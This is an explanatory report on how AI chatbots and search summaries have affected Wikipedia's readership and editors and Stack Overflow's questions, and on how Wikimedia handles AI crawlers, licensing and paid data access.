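Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also ran a placebo test that treated March 2024 as the arrival date of AI Overviews, and found no significant effect. But they had only five months of earlier data. The estimated effect remains statistically significant if the two languages would have drifted apart after May anyway by up to 40% of the largest change seen beforehand, or 35% for French. Drift of 50% could leave the data consistent with no effect. A comparison with Japanese, which ended before Google launched the feature in Japan, gave a drop of 16.5%. All three comparisons show a drop, but its size depends heavily on the language chosen.

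*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Google generally argues that AI Overviews make searching easier and link people to helpful pages, so they may increase traffic to publishers. Referral counts do miss some benefits, such as a reader finding a more suitable page, but they would include any extra clicks to Wikipedia that came from people searching more. Recruiting editors depends on whether people reach a page they can edit.

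Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users that supports their conclusion. In it, AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results. But another study they cite found that more people commented in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. AI Overviews frequently link to Reddit, which often ranks below other sites in ordinary results. Wikipedia had less to gain because it was already near the top of many results pages.

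### Two studies of ChatGPT's first year

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024), a study from King's College London, found no general fall in readership before AI Overviews. It covered 12 language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. Six of the languages, including English and Arabic, were widely spoken in places where ChatGPT was available. The other six, including Russian and Persian, were spoken mainly in countries where it was unavailable for all or most of the period.

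After ChatGPT's release, Wikipedia page views rose by 7.5% in English and 18% in Arabic, but fell by 8.5% in Swahili. The estimated rise averaged about 8% where ChatGPT was available and 15% where it was not. King's College London's summary of the research, *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025), describes this as slower growth rather than a fall.

The slower growth is weak evidence of an effect. Each group has only six languages, and the estimates in the second range from a 6% fall in Russian to a 30% rise in Persian, so the gap between the averages could easily be due to chance. War and restrictions on internet access also affected some of these languages, and Villa left Russian and Persian out of his analysis for that reason. The word "growth" can also mislead, because the researchers' model allows for a steady trend in each language over the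 three years, so readership that had been falling and then levelled off would count as a rise.

In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) suspected that totals for whole Wikipedia editions obscured differences between articles. They asked GPT-3.5 to write an encyclopedia article from the title of each of 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020, then scored how closely its text matched the real article in meaning. They classed articles scoring above the median as similar, meaning that ChatGPT could more easily replace them.

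Among articles up to six months old, views of similar articles changed little after ChatGPT's release, while views of dissimilar ones rose. Similar articles therefore had about 29,000 fewer monthly views than expected had they followed the same trend as dissimilar ones. People may have turned to ChatGPT for the similar subjects and kept reading Wikipedia on the others.

But the study looked at articles soon after their creation, so those it measured in late 2023 were mostly different from those it measured in early 2022. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not write accurately about later events. A few heavily read articles about news in 2023 could raise the average for dissimilar articles even if ChatGPT had drawn nobody away.

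The results from King's, Lyu and colleagues, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan can all be correct. The ChatGPT studies end before Google began showing AI summaries to people who had not asked for them, and many readers were not yet using chatbots in 2023. The King's researchers also counted all page views, so a 5% loss of search visits would lower their total by less than 5%. A drop that small would be hard to see among monthly changes caused by news, holidays and school terms.

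### Changes in younger readers' habits

Henner doubts that AI is the main cause of the decline, calling it "an accelerant, not the fire". He argues that younger people take in short fragments as they scroll through social media, whereas older people would have searched for an article. The Foundation also named social video as a cause in 2025.

Pageview counts for some Wikipedia articles fell long before ChatGPT. According to Vipul Naik's *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)*, views of articles on colours had been falling since early 2013 and views of articles on the most populous countries since 2010. But these counts left out the mobile site, so part of the decline came from readers switching to phones.

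Villa's results partly support Henner. English Wikipedia lost a smaller share of its readers than any other edition in the sample, while Spanish and Portuguese views have fallen by more than half since January 2021. If AI were the only cause, we would expect English to be among the worst affected, because English speakers use chatbots heavily and the models tend to work best in English.

In all eight languages, readership fell most for articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology, by 43% to 85%, while articles about people and places held up much better. This pattern fits either explanation, because chatbots and the videos students watch are both good at explaining equations. Villa thinks language models are probably the largest cause, and that social media, apps and changes in how Google ranks pages also contributed.

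Timing is more helpful, because a generation's habits change over many years, which does not fit a 21% drop in a single year for the career articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate also accounts for any change in habits that affected English, German and French readers alike. Visits were already declining, and AI Overviews probably reduced them somewhat further. To estimate how much of the rest of the decline comes from changing habits, researchers would need readership figures by age, which Wikipedia's public counts don't include.

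### From readers to new editors

The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) wrote in its bulletin of 17 March that the drop in readers was affecting new accounts and contributions, but gave no figures. Independent evidence is mixed. The King's researchers found no significant change in edits or editors on English Wikipedia in ChatGPT's first year. Lyu and colleagues found about seven fewer monthly edits on new articles similar to ChatGPT's output than on dissimilar ones, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They found no clear difference for articles older than ten months. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, the number of questions fell quickly after ChatGPT's release.

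The Wikimedia Foundation's draft 2026–27 annual plan puts Wikipedia's monthly readers at about 1.5 billion and its editors at about 273,000, or about 182 editors per million readers. The reader figure is a count of devices. The editor figure is the average number of registered accounts, apparently those with at least one edit in a month, plus 10% for unregistered editors.

Suppose the number of readers falls by 8%, the same percentage as page views, and the same share of readers take up editing as before:

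1.5 billion × 0.08 = 120 million fewer readers

120 million × 182 per million ≈ 21,800 fewer editors

The same calculation with the plan's 7.7 million donors gives a loss of about 616,000 donors.

The weakest assumption is that the readers lost to AI summaries were as likely to edit as other readers. An AI summary most easily replaces a visit by someone who wants one date and would have left within seconds. People who read a whole article and notice that something is missing are more likely to edit and to keep visiting.

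| Missing readers' likelihood of editing, compared with the average reader | Editors lost |
|---|---|
| Equal | 21,800 |
| Half | 10,900 |
| One-tenth | 2,200 |

Any loss of editors would also take time to appear. Most of this month's editors started earlier, and they don't leave because other people get answers from Google. Fewer readers would first mean fewer new editors, and the total would then shrink as experienced editors left without replacements. This may be why the number of people making five or more edits a month on English Wikipedia has held up so far.

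Past figures also contradict the assumption that a fixed share of readers take up editing. Henner's data imply that new accounts per million page views fell 30%, from 19.6 in 2016 to 13.7 in 2025. If the 2016 rate had held, the 9% fall in views would have reduced monthly registrations from 317,000 to about 289,000. They fell to 202,000, so the loss of views explains only about a quarter of the decline.

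The shift to phones could explain some of the rest. Mobile devices' share of Wikimedia traffic rose from 62% in 2016 to 74% in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Contributors/Account Creation Experiments* lists obstacles to opening an account, including a confusing form, blocks on some internet addresses and options that are hard to find on a phone. The project aimed for a 5% relative increase in the share of people who finish creating an account on the mobile site. To offset an 8% loss of readers, the share who become editors would have to rise by about 8.7%.

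The Foundation's bulletin also announced an experiment called Reader to Contributor Baseline. It will measure how many readers create accounts and whether the rate depends on how they reached the site. If people who come from search engines rarely register, losing them will reduce the number of editors by less than the simple estimate. The Foundation is meanwhile trying to limit the loss of readers. One target Datta lists is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December 2026.

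### Whether articles decay

Losing readers could also discourage people who already edit. Henner describes the reward as knowing that people read what you write. Chinese-language editors outside mainland China contributed much less after the mainland blocked Wikipedia in 2005, but they had lost fellow editors as well as readers. Editors may still take some satisfaction in the wide audience their work reaches through AI summaries, even if they never see those readers. In its plan, the Foundation proposes showing editors how often other websites link to the pages they work on.

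No study has shown that articles became worse because AI summaries reduced their readership. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raised the possibility but did not test it. Researchers could do so by following the articles that lost the most search visits and having experts check them for errors and outdated statements over several years.

Villa looked at the opposite effect, whether neglected articles lose more readers. A Wikipedia editor had told him of a theory among Spanish-language editors that Google was ranking their articles lower because they were out of date. Villa compared the 10% of articles that had been substantially edited most recently to the 10% that had gone longest without a substantial edit. In English, the recently edited articles lost 7% of their views and the neglected ones lost 34%. In Japanese, the difference was only one percentage point.

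If neglect drives readers away, the decline could reinforce itself, with fewer readers producing fewer editors and staler articles. But editors also tend to update articles people are already reading. An article on a politician who wins an election will gain both edits and views, even if the edits attract nobody. Villa found that neglect still predicted a modest part of the decline after he accounted for subject, length, quality and other differences, but subject and language mattered more.

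### The Foundation's own AI summaries

In June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI summaries on Wikipedia itself, to make difficult articles easier for people with different reading levels. Cohere's Aya model would write a short summary at the top of an article on the mobile site. Readers who opted in would see a yellow "unverified" label and could tap to open the summary.

Editors objected almost immediately. 404 Media reported that one replied "Yuck". Others argued that the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation as a serious source, and that Google's use of AI summaries was no reason for Wikipedia to adopt them. One editor objected that people can correct each other's mistakes on Wikipedia, but the trial would put text that volunteers couldn't edit, from a single unreliable AI model, in the most prominent place on the page. Articles also already open with a summary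 that editors have written and argued over.

The Foundation paused the trial within about ten days. It acknowledged that it should have introduced the idea better and said it would not bring summaries to Wikipedia without involving editors. The halt left open whether people who read a summary on Wikipedia go on to read or edit the article below it. The trial might not have settled this anyway, because readers who choose to see AI summaries may differ from those who don't.

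The Foundation's 2026–27 plans for keeping readers rely on Wikipedia's existing content. Datta lists new ways to present it to casual visitors, encouragement for readers to open accounts, and a campaign for four million new installations of Wikipedia's apps, whose users read far more pages a month than people on the mobile site. The Foundation also hopes at least four companies will feature Wikimedia content prominently and credit it properly, so that people who get an answer elsewhere can still find the article and edit it.

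## Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Programmers posted about 207,000 new questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. Wikipedia, by contrast, has lost only a modest share of its readers since chatbots arrived.

### How the site worked

Suppose a programmer updates a library (a package of ready-made code) and her program stops working. On Stack Overflow she would post the error message and relevant code, with tags such as "python". Other users would write answers and vote on them, and she could mark one as accepted. Votes earned the writers reputation points, which gradually unlocked powers such as closing unclear or duplicate questions. Users also elected moderators, who could suspend people for breaking the rules.

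The thread then stayed online for anyone who hit the same error. The archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers under Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse the text if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. The company behind the site also published data dumps. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers used text from the wider Stack Exchange network to train Meta's first LLaMA model and models based on The Pile, an open corpus. Each thread pairs a problem in ordinary language with code that solves it, which closely resembles what people now ask of coding models.

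### Two stages of decline

The table shows monthly averages calculated from totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Those totals come from Stack Overflow's Data Explorer, which lets anyone query the site's database.

| Period | New questions a month | Change in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 182,000 | |
| 2022 | 111,400 | −8% a year since 2016 |
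| 2023 | 65,700 | −41% |
| 2024 | 33,200 | −49% |
| 2025 | 9,100 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 1,800 | −81% |

Recent counts shrink a little after publication because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. PPC Land's figure for July 2026 was 1,442, but about a week later Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) gave 1,304. The only figure for late October comes from *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an AI-written blog, which puts the count below 1,000 a month. The post also claims that this had been true for a year, which the July figures contradict.

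The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each month fell by about 71,000 between 2016 and 2022, which is 39% of the total decline so far. Nearly all of that drop happened before ChatGPT's release. Measured from the peak month in 2014, the share is nearly half. After the release, the number of questions fell much faster. People asked 109,000 questions in 2025. They would have asked about 1.05 million if the number had kept falling by 8% a year, or about 820,000 at the faster rate of 2020 to 2022.

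The explanations for the early decline resemble those for Wikipedia's. One is that the easy questions already had answers, as *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies* (2022) suggested a few months before ChatGPT's release. The other is that the site put newcomers off. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. Both problems had existed for years by 2022, so neither explains why the decline sped up so much then. The spread of AI tools fits the timing better. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44% of developers in its annual survey used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

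### ChatGPT's first six months

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The others were the Russian edition of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. A difference-in-differences analysis of weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023 found that Stack Overflow averaged 15% fewer posts than expected in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. The paper treats 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites also used ChatGPT.

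"Posts" includes both questions and answers. Questions alone fell by an estimated 10%, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking, possibly because a good answer now reached fewer people.

| Author's earlier posts | Change in posts, compared with similar sites |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
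| More than 100 | −15% |

Newcomers were therefore not the main loss. The site did not lose mostly bad posts either. The share of questions with more negative than positive votes stayed flat, but it should have dropped if people had taken only their poor questions to ChatGPT. Votes are a crude measure of quality, though, since a simple question can be very popular.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes specific to Stack Overflow. They repeated their own analysis of Reddit using 66 fake launch dates from before ChatGPT existed. Trends in different kinds of forum were already diverging fast enough to produce apparent effects as large as the published ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked for this by allowing each site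 its own trend, and their result held. The exact figures of 15% and 25% are still uncertain, but existing trends are a much less convincing explanation for the 92% fall in yearly questions between 2022 and 2025.

### Why Reddit held up

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline on Stack Overflow, of about a million visitors a day, or 12%. They found no detectable decline in Reddit forums on the same programming topics. They attribute the difference to "social fabric". People go to Stack Overflow for an answer and leave, whereas developers on Reddit also go for each other's company, which ChatGPT could not easily replace.

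This explanation depends on social ties that the researchers did not measure but inferred from earlier work describing Reddit as the more sociable site. Ibrahim and Zaki also reported results that make it harder to accept. They compared 26 Reddit forums where people mostly want facts, such as legal advice and technical support, with 90 hobby forums. Posts in the factual forums rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide even the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit. If forums for factual questions also kept their posters, something else about Reddit may have protected them, such as its greater tolerance of vague or repeated questions.

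Questions also fell on a smaller Stack Exchange site, for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports a 90% drop, from 8,316 questions in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The site's experts had begun to withdraw earlier. Users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022.

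Burtch and colleagues disagree with del Rio-Chanona and colleagues about newcomers. They found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were the most likely to leave. The two teams measured how new a user was in different ways, since a five-year-old account may never have posted. They also used different baselines. Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier.

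### Harder questions, but fewer of them

Han and colleagues followed Stack Overflow for three years after ChatGPT's release. They used a language model to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty, after checking it against questions whose difficulty four people had agreed on. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. A second measure, a count of the branches and loops in the code people post, shifted only slightly in the same direction, ending about 5% above its earlier trend across 13 programming languages.

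Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while harder knowledge persists. Advanced questions have held up as a share of all questions, but their number has probably fallen too. If the Python percentages applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025, a drop of nearly 90%.

The remaining questions also concern newer subjects. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) studied people who, before ChatGPT, had mostly answered questions. In the year after its release, these people posted fewer answers and asked about as many questions as before, but more of their questions were about new and fast-growing topics. In Han and colleagues' data, the share of tags naming OpenAI's programming interface grew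 almost nineteenfold, though only to 0.15%.

A model could learn most from difficult and novel questions, because it can already handle the rest. These questions also tend to go unanswered for longer. On the Ethereum site, the median time to a first answer rose from 3.35 hours to 12.83 hours after 2022.

### What models lose

Suppose the programmer's library changes again in 2026. She asks a chatbot about the error, tries two suggestions that fail and a third that works. Nobody else can find that solution, and the next model cannot learn it from a public page. In 2025 people added 109,000 questions to an archive of about 24 million, so a model trained on it learns mostly about software from before ChatGPT.

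However, Stack Overflow was never a reliable guide to new versions. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that 58.4% of the outdated answers they examined were probably already outdated when posted. Users updated only 20.5% of outdated answers after someone noticed the problem. That share is unlikely to have risen now that far fewer people use the site.

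Models can also learn about new software from other sources, and they have become much better at programming while the number of new questions has dwindled. General programming skill evidently doesn't depend on a steady supply of new threads. Models may still need those threads to learn the details of a new release, depending on what the other sources contain.

Documentation usually appears with a library's release, and a model can retrieve it without being trained on it. PPC Land reports that Google has opened a service that lets software retrieve about 40 million pages of documentation, which it re-indexes every 24 hours. But documentation describes how a library should behave, while many Stack Overflow threads recorded how it failed in practice.

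Public code shows what worked, though usually not what the programmer tried first or why it failed. Comments and reviews sometimes explain this, but they may be becoming scarcer too. *Coding Alone?*, a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that the amount of code people produce has become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and discussions.

Test runs are the best substitute for new Stack Overflow answers. A model can install a new software version, run the program, read the error and try again, and developers can train models on the results. This works when a failure is quick and obvious, but less well when a setting leaves a program insecure or a fault appears only under heavy use, because the test passes and the model gets no sign that anything is wrong.

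Private conversations with chatbots most closely resemble the old threads. They contain the question, the failed attempts and often a message saying that the last one worked. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that these records belong to the companies that run the models. A company with many users can learn from them where its terms allow, but its competitors, academics and developers of open models cannot. Other programmers also can't correct a bad answer in a private chat. The strongest companies may therefore lose little from Stack Overflow's decline, despite the large loss to the public.

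No published study appears to test whether models now make more mistakes with recent software because there are fewer threads about it. Researchers could test models on libraries of similar age and popularity, some with many public threads and some with few, with and without giving the models the documentation.

### The ban, the strike and the deletions

On 5 December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, the volunteer moderators who happened to be on Stack Overflow that weekend banned AI text, at first temporarily. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) explains that people were posting thousands of answers that looked right but were often wrong, and only an expert reading closely could tell. Moderators could not keep up by judging each post, so they began to suspend the users responsible. The ban covers using AI to reword text as well as to write it, and was still in force in July 2026.

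Some AI-written answers probably got through. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer a sample of Stack Overflow questions and compared its answers with those from users. After ChatGPT's release, people who had previously mostly asked questions began to post more answers, and their answers became more like GPT-3.5's. Askers also accepted a smaller share of them.

In 2023 the company told moderators that, in most cases, they could no longer remove answers just because AI had written them. Moderators and other volunteers across Stack Exchange went on strike on 5 June. They objected that the order overrode communities' own decisions and that the private instructions differed from the public version. The company had also stopped publishing its data dump, saying it wanted to prevent misuse by organisations seeking to profit from the community's work. The strikers added the dump's return to their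 demands. DevClass reported that 113 of the network's 538 moderators had signed their open letter.

The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. The company changed the AI policy so that moderators could enforce bans again, and made commitments about the dumps and the Data Explorer. It also promised moderators at least seven working days to comment on binding rules for the whole network. The strike began after the period covered by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, so it cannot have affected their estimate, but it may have contributed to the fall later in 2023.

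In May 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users deleted their answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training data, and the site banned them, according to a report quoted in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. The deletions could have had little effect on training, because earlier dumps already contained the answers and the licence allowed reuse. Zamani and Conboy, who followed contributors' reactions to the company's AI ventures, found complaints about credit, pay and control. Wikimedia also has contracts with AI companies, but it is a non-profit, whereas the investment group Prosus bought Stack Overflow for $1.8 billion in 2021.

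### A business built on the archive

The public counts do not show the "surge of new problems to be solved and questions to be asked" that Stack Overflow, in a post about its traffic, once predicted AI tools would bring. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company now argues that its public site is only one part of its business. It licenses the archive for training and retrieval, and sells Stack Internal, a system that organises a firm's technical knowledge for its staff and AI agents. Techzine noted that the owners had reported growing revenue even as the number of questions fell.

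People still use the site, but for different things. In the company's 2026 survey of about 31,000 technologists, 64% said they visited less often for simple questions. Hermes also reports that 27% contributed less and 16% now came only to check what an AI had told them. In 2023, the company recruited respondents partly through its own site. If it still does, these figures probably understate the change, because people who have stopped visiting are less likely to take part.

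In June 2026 the company announced Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents exchange solutions and check one another's. Programmers sign in to claim their agents, which ties each agent's reputation to its owner. An agent that solves a problem with a software library could post the fix there, making public some of the knowledge that has moved into private chats. But models would write most of the text, and its reliability would depend on whether the agents had run the code and whether any of their owners had read the result.

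## Charging AI companies for access to Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation has contracts with AI companies under which it charges for delivering Wikipedia's text. Unlike Stack Overflow's owner, which licenses its archive to AI companies, the foundation cannot sell permission to use the text, because Wikipedia's free licence already gives that permission to everyone. The fees now more than cover the cost of the service, but they do little to address the loss of editors.

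### Why crawlers cost more than readers

AI companies collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages one after another. A crawler's page view tends to cost the Foundation more than a person's, because people mostly read the same articles as one another.

The Wikimedia Foundation keeps cached copies of recently requested pages in data centres around the world. If 10,000 people in one region read about a new pope, the nearest data centre can serve most of them from a single copy. If a crawler requests 10,000 obscure articles once each, few will be cached there, so most of the requests go to a core data centre, which costs more. The median English article gets about one view a week, so most of the encyclopedia is expensive to serve to crawlers. Human readers can also be expensive to serve during a major event because, according to the Foundation's *Bot Traffic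 at Wikimedia*, editors keep updating the article and their changes make the cached copies out of date.

In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, which core data centres have to serve. If both percentages describe the same kind of request, a bot's page view was more than three times as likely as a person's to need a core data centre. Bandwidth for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting images for AI models.

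This constant load leaves less spare capacity for busy days. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled normal network traffic. Some of the Foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

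The Foundation may have caused part of the problem. HaeB, who works on the Wikipedia editors' newsletter, commented that the Foundation had published no dump of Commons media for over a decade, so companies had no approved way to get the images in bulk. Mueller replied that a dump might help researchers but would not necessarily stop companies from crawling, since they are likely to want one tool that works on every website. Crawlers were also copying text already available in dumps.

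### Limits on automated requests

In March 2026 the Foundation began limiting how fast programs can request data through its APIs. About a third of API requests came from software that did not identify itself, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). The provisional limits in MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026) allow 500 requests an hour from an unidentified program and 10,000 from one that logs in. Bots that a wiki's community has approved get a much higher limit.

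At one article per request, an unidentified program would need 600 days to copy English Wikipedia's 7.2 million articles, and a logged-in program would need 30 days. But a company that spread the work over 1,000 internet addresses could finish in under 15 hours without logging in. MediaWiki reports that scrapers increasingly send requests through home internet connections to look like ordinary readers.

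By July 2026 the Foundation could stop only about 30% of abusive requests, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The same article attributed nearly a third of the most demanding traffic to automated scraping. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) specifies that this share refers to bots associated with AI training. The earlier figure of 65% covered all bots, so the lower figure is not evidence of an improvement.

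The limits have also caused trouble for volunteers who write software for Wikipedia. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026) records that stricter enforcement interfered with logins to the Dashboard in January 2026, apparently because its software did not identify itself in the required way. On the developers' mailing list Wikitech-l (2026), Sohom Datta objected that adding a new login system to a home-made bot takes a lot of work, and that some of these bots do essential moderation. Datta was most uncomfortable that the announcement pointed heavy users to a paid service, since volunteers had spent hours curating the data. The Foundation replied that volunteers did not have to switch, that tools on its own servers were exempt, and that people could ask for free access to the paid service if their work served Wikimedia's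 mission.

### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells

A company whose chatbot looks up Wikipedia articles all day needs current text at high volume and a supplier who is obliged to keep the service running. Wikimedia Enterprise sells this under contract. Its three main products are the latest version of any article on request, a full copy of each language edition, updated hourly, and a live stream of changes (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026). A developer who needs Wikipedia only once, to train a model, can download a free dump instead.

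The service also saves customers some of the work of cleaning the text. It supplies tables, references and citations in a form that software can read, whereas many training datasets lose them. Newer scores estimate how badly an article needs sources and how unreliable its existing sources are. A developer could use them to leave out poorly sourced articles, which most free datasets include.

Google became a customer in 2022. In January 2026, for Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the service named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time. According to *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*, Amazon and Meta were already partners, the other three had signed up within the previous year, and the financial terms were not public. The smaller partners include Ecosia, a search engine, and Pleias, which builds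 language models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the January list, but customers may choose to remain anonymous.

The latest annual accounts, in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report fiscal year 2024-2025*, cover the year to June 2025, before the January announcement.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
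| Expenses | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Profit or loss | −$0.4 million | $3.9 million |

Enterprise's revenue was 4.0% of the Foundation's total. The service had 13 commercial customers, including some on trial and some who provide support other than money. Since 2022 it has made an overall profit of only $646,000, because it lost money in its early years. The Foundation has capped Enterprise's share of its annual revenue at 30%, so that most of its money keeps coming from small donors. Based on 2024–25 revenue, the cap would be about $62 million.

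These accounts don't show whether AI companies now pay for the load they create. Mueller and colleagues measured the load as a share of traffic, not in dollars, and companies that crawl without a contract pay nothing towards it.

### What the licence requires

Wikipedia's text is under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. People who share the text publicly must give credit, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. If they publish an adaptation, they must put it under the same licence. Editors keep the copyright in what they write, so the Wikimedia Foundation could not sell a company an exemption from these conditions.

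The licence's conditions apply only when someone needs the copyright holder's permission. In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission, and whether it covers model training is the main question in the lawsuits against AI companies. Creative Commons (2025), the non-profit that writes the licences, advises that copyright law often permits training, so a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent it.

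Even when a developer needs permission, the attribution and ShareAlike conditions apply only when someone makes the work or an adaptation of it public, as Creative Commons explains in a guide to AI training. The table applies this reasoning to the article on the 10th Tank Corps.

| Use of the article | Must the user follow the licence? |
|---|---|
| A company trains a model on it privately | Probably not |
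| A company publishes a dataset containing it | Yes |
| A chatbot fetches it and reproduces a paragraph | Disputed |
| A chatbot gives only the date the corps was formed | No, because copyright does not protect facts |

Publishing the trained model is harder to classify. Models can memorise passages, and at present the only way to detect this is to check whether their output closely resembles the original. If a court treated a model as an adaptation of the articles in its training data, ShareAlike might require the developer to release it under Wikipedia's licence. The answer may also differ between countries. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) notes that some countries have broad exceptions that make AI development lawful whatever the licence says.

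*Commons Captured* (2026), a draft paper, argues that the licence was meant to secure credit and sharing but provides no way to enforce either on AI systems. The Foundation has proposed a narrower use for the licence. In October 2026, it submitted a brief in the New York case that combines authors' and publishers' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), the Foundation argued that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If so, a chatbot that reproduced a retrieved Wikipedia passage would have to credit Wikipedia and keep the passage under the same licence.

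The brief also argues that scraping a page should not count as a "use" under copyright law at all. The Foundation's complaint about crawlers is therefore about its servers, not its copyright. According to Wright (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, one reason for accepting training is that language models also help Wikimedia, for example by finding personal information that people have posted illegally.

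The US government has also told the court that training by itself is a highly transformative fair use, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The judge accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November, and *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Foundation's among those supporting neither side. The judge had not ruled on fair use when Hendrix wrote five days later. If he adopts the Foundation's view, AI companies will owe Wikipedia nothing for training and will pay only if they want the service.

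### Why the money does little for editor numbers

Enterprise's income helps pay for servers, staff and software, and could replace some of the donations the Foundation loses as its readership falls. Editors remain unpaid. Dividing the 2024–25 profit equally among the roughly 273,000 people who edit Wikipedia in a month would give each about $14 for the year. Even $62 million, the most the cap would allow, would give each less than $230 before deducting costs.

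The money could still help indirectly if it paid for tools that retain new editors. But one such tool, the Newcomer Homepage, brought only modest gains, and the success of these tools depends more on their design than on adding a few million dollars to a budget of about $209 million.

A contract also does nothing to bring readers back. If Enterprise helps a chatbot retrieve articles faster and more accurately, even fewer people may visit Wikipedia. A sale that benefits Wikipedia's servers could therefore make it harder to recruit new editors, unless the chatbot's answers send enough people to the site.

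### Payment, credit and motivation

Paying editors directly is an alternative, but economists warn that payment can "crowd out" other motives. People who were glad to do something as a favour may start to see it as a badly paid job. An editor who checks new pages out of loyalty to Wikipedia might stop when a small stipend ends, even though they did the work unpaid before it began.

The evidence from Wikipedia is clearer in support of recognition than for or against payment. In Gallus's study, a badge with no cash value persuaded more newcomers to the German edition to stay. Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) cites research in which creators sometimes valued credit more than money, though that research covers creators in general. The Open Knowledge Association's paid translators show that money can produce text, but not whether unpaid editors contribute less when others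 are paid for similar work.

Researchers could test whether payment crowds out editors' own motivation by offering a stipend to a random half of those who volunteer for a patrolling scheme. They would need to follow both groups after the payments stopped, because an increase in patrolling during the scheme could hide a lasting loss of interest.

Gallus's award recognised a particular person in front of other editors, whereas a chatbot would normally credit "Wikipedia" and link to the article. Readers would have to open the page history to see which editor found the date for the tank corps article. Such a link may help mainly by bringing in readers, some of whom become editors, and by showing existing editors that people use their work.

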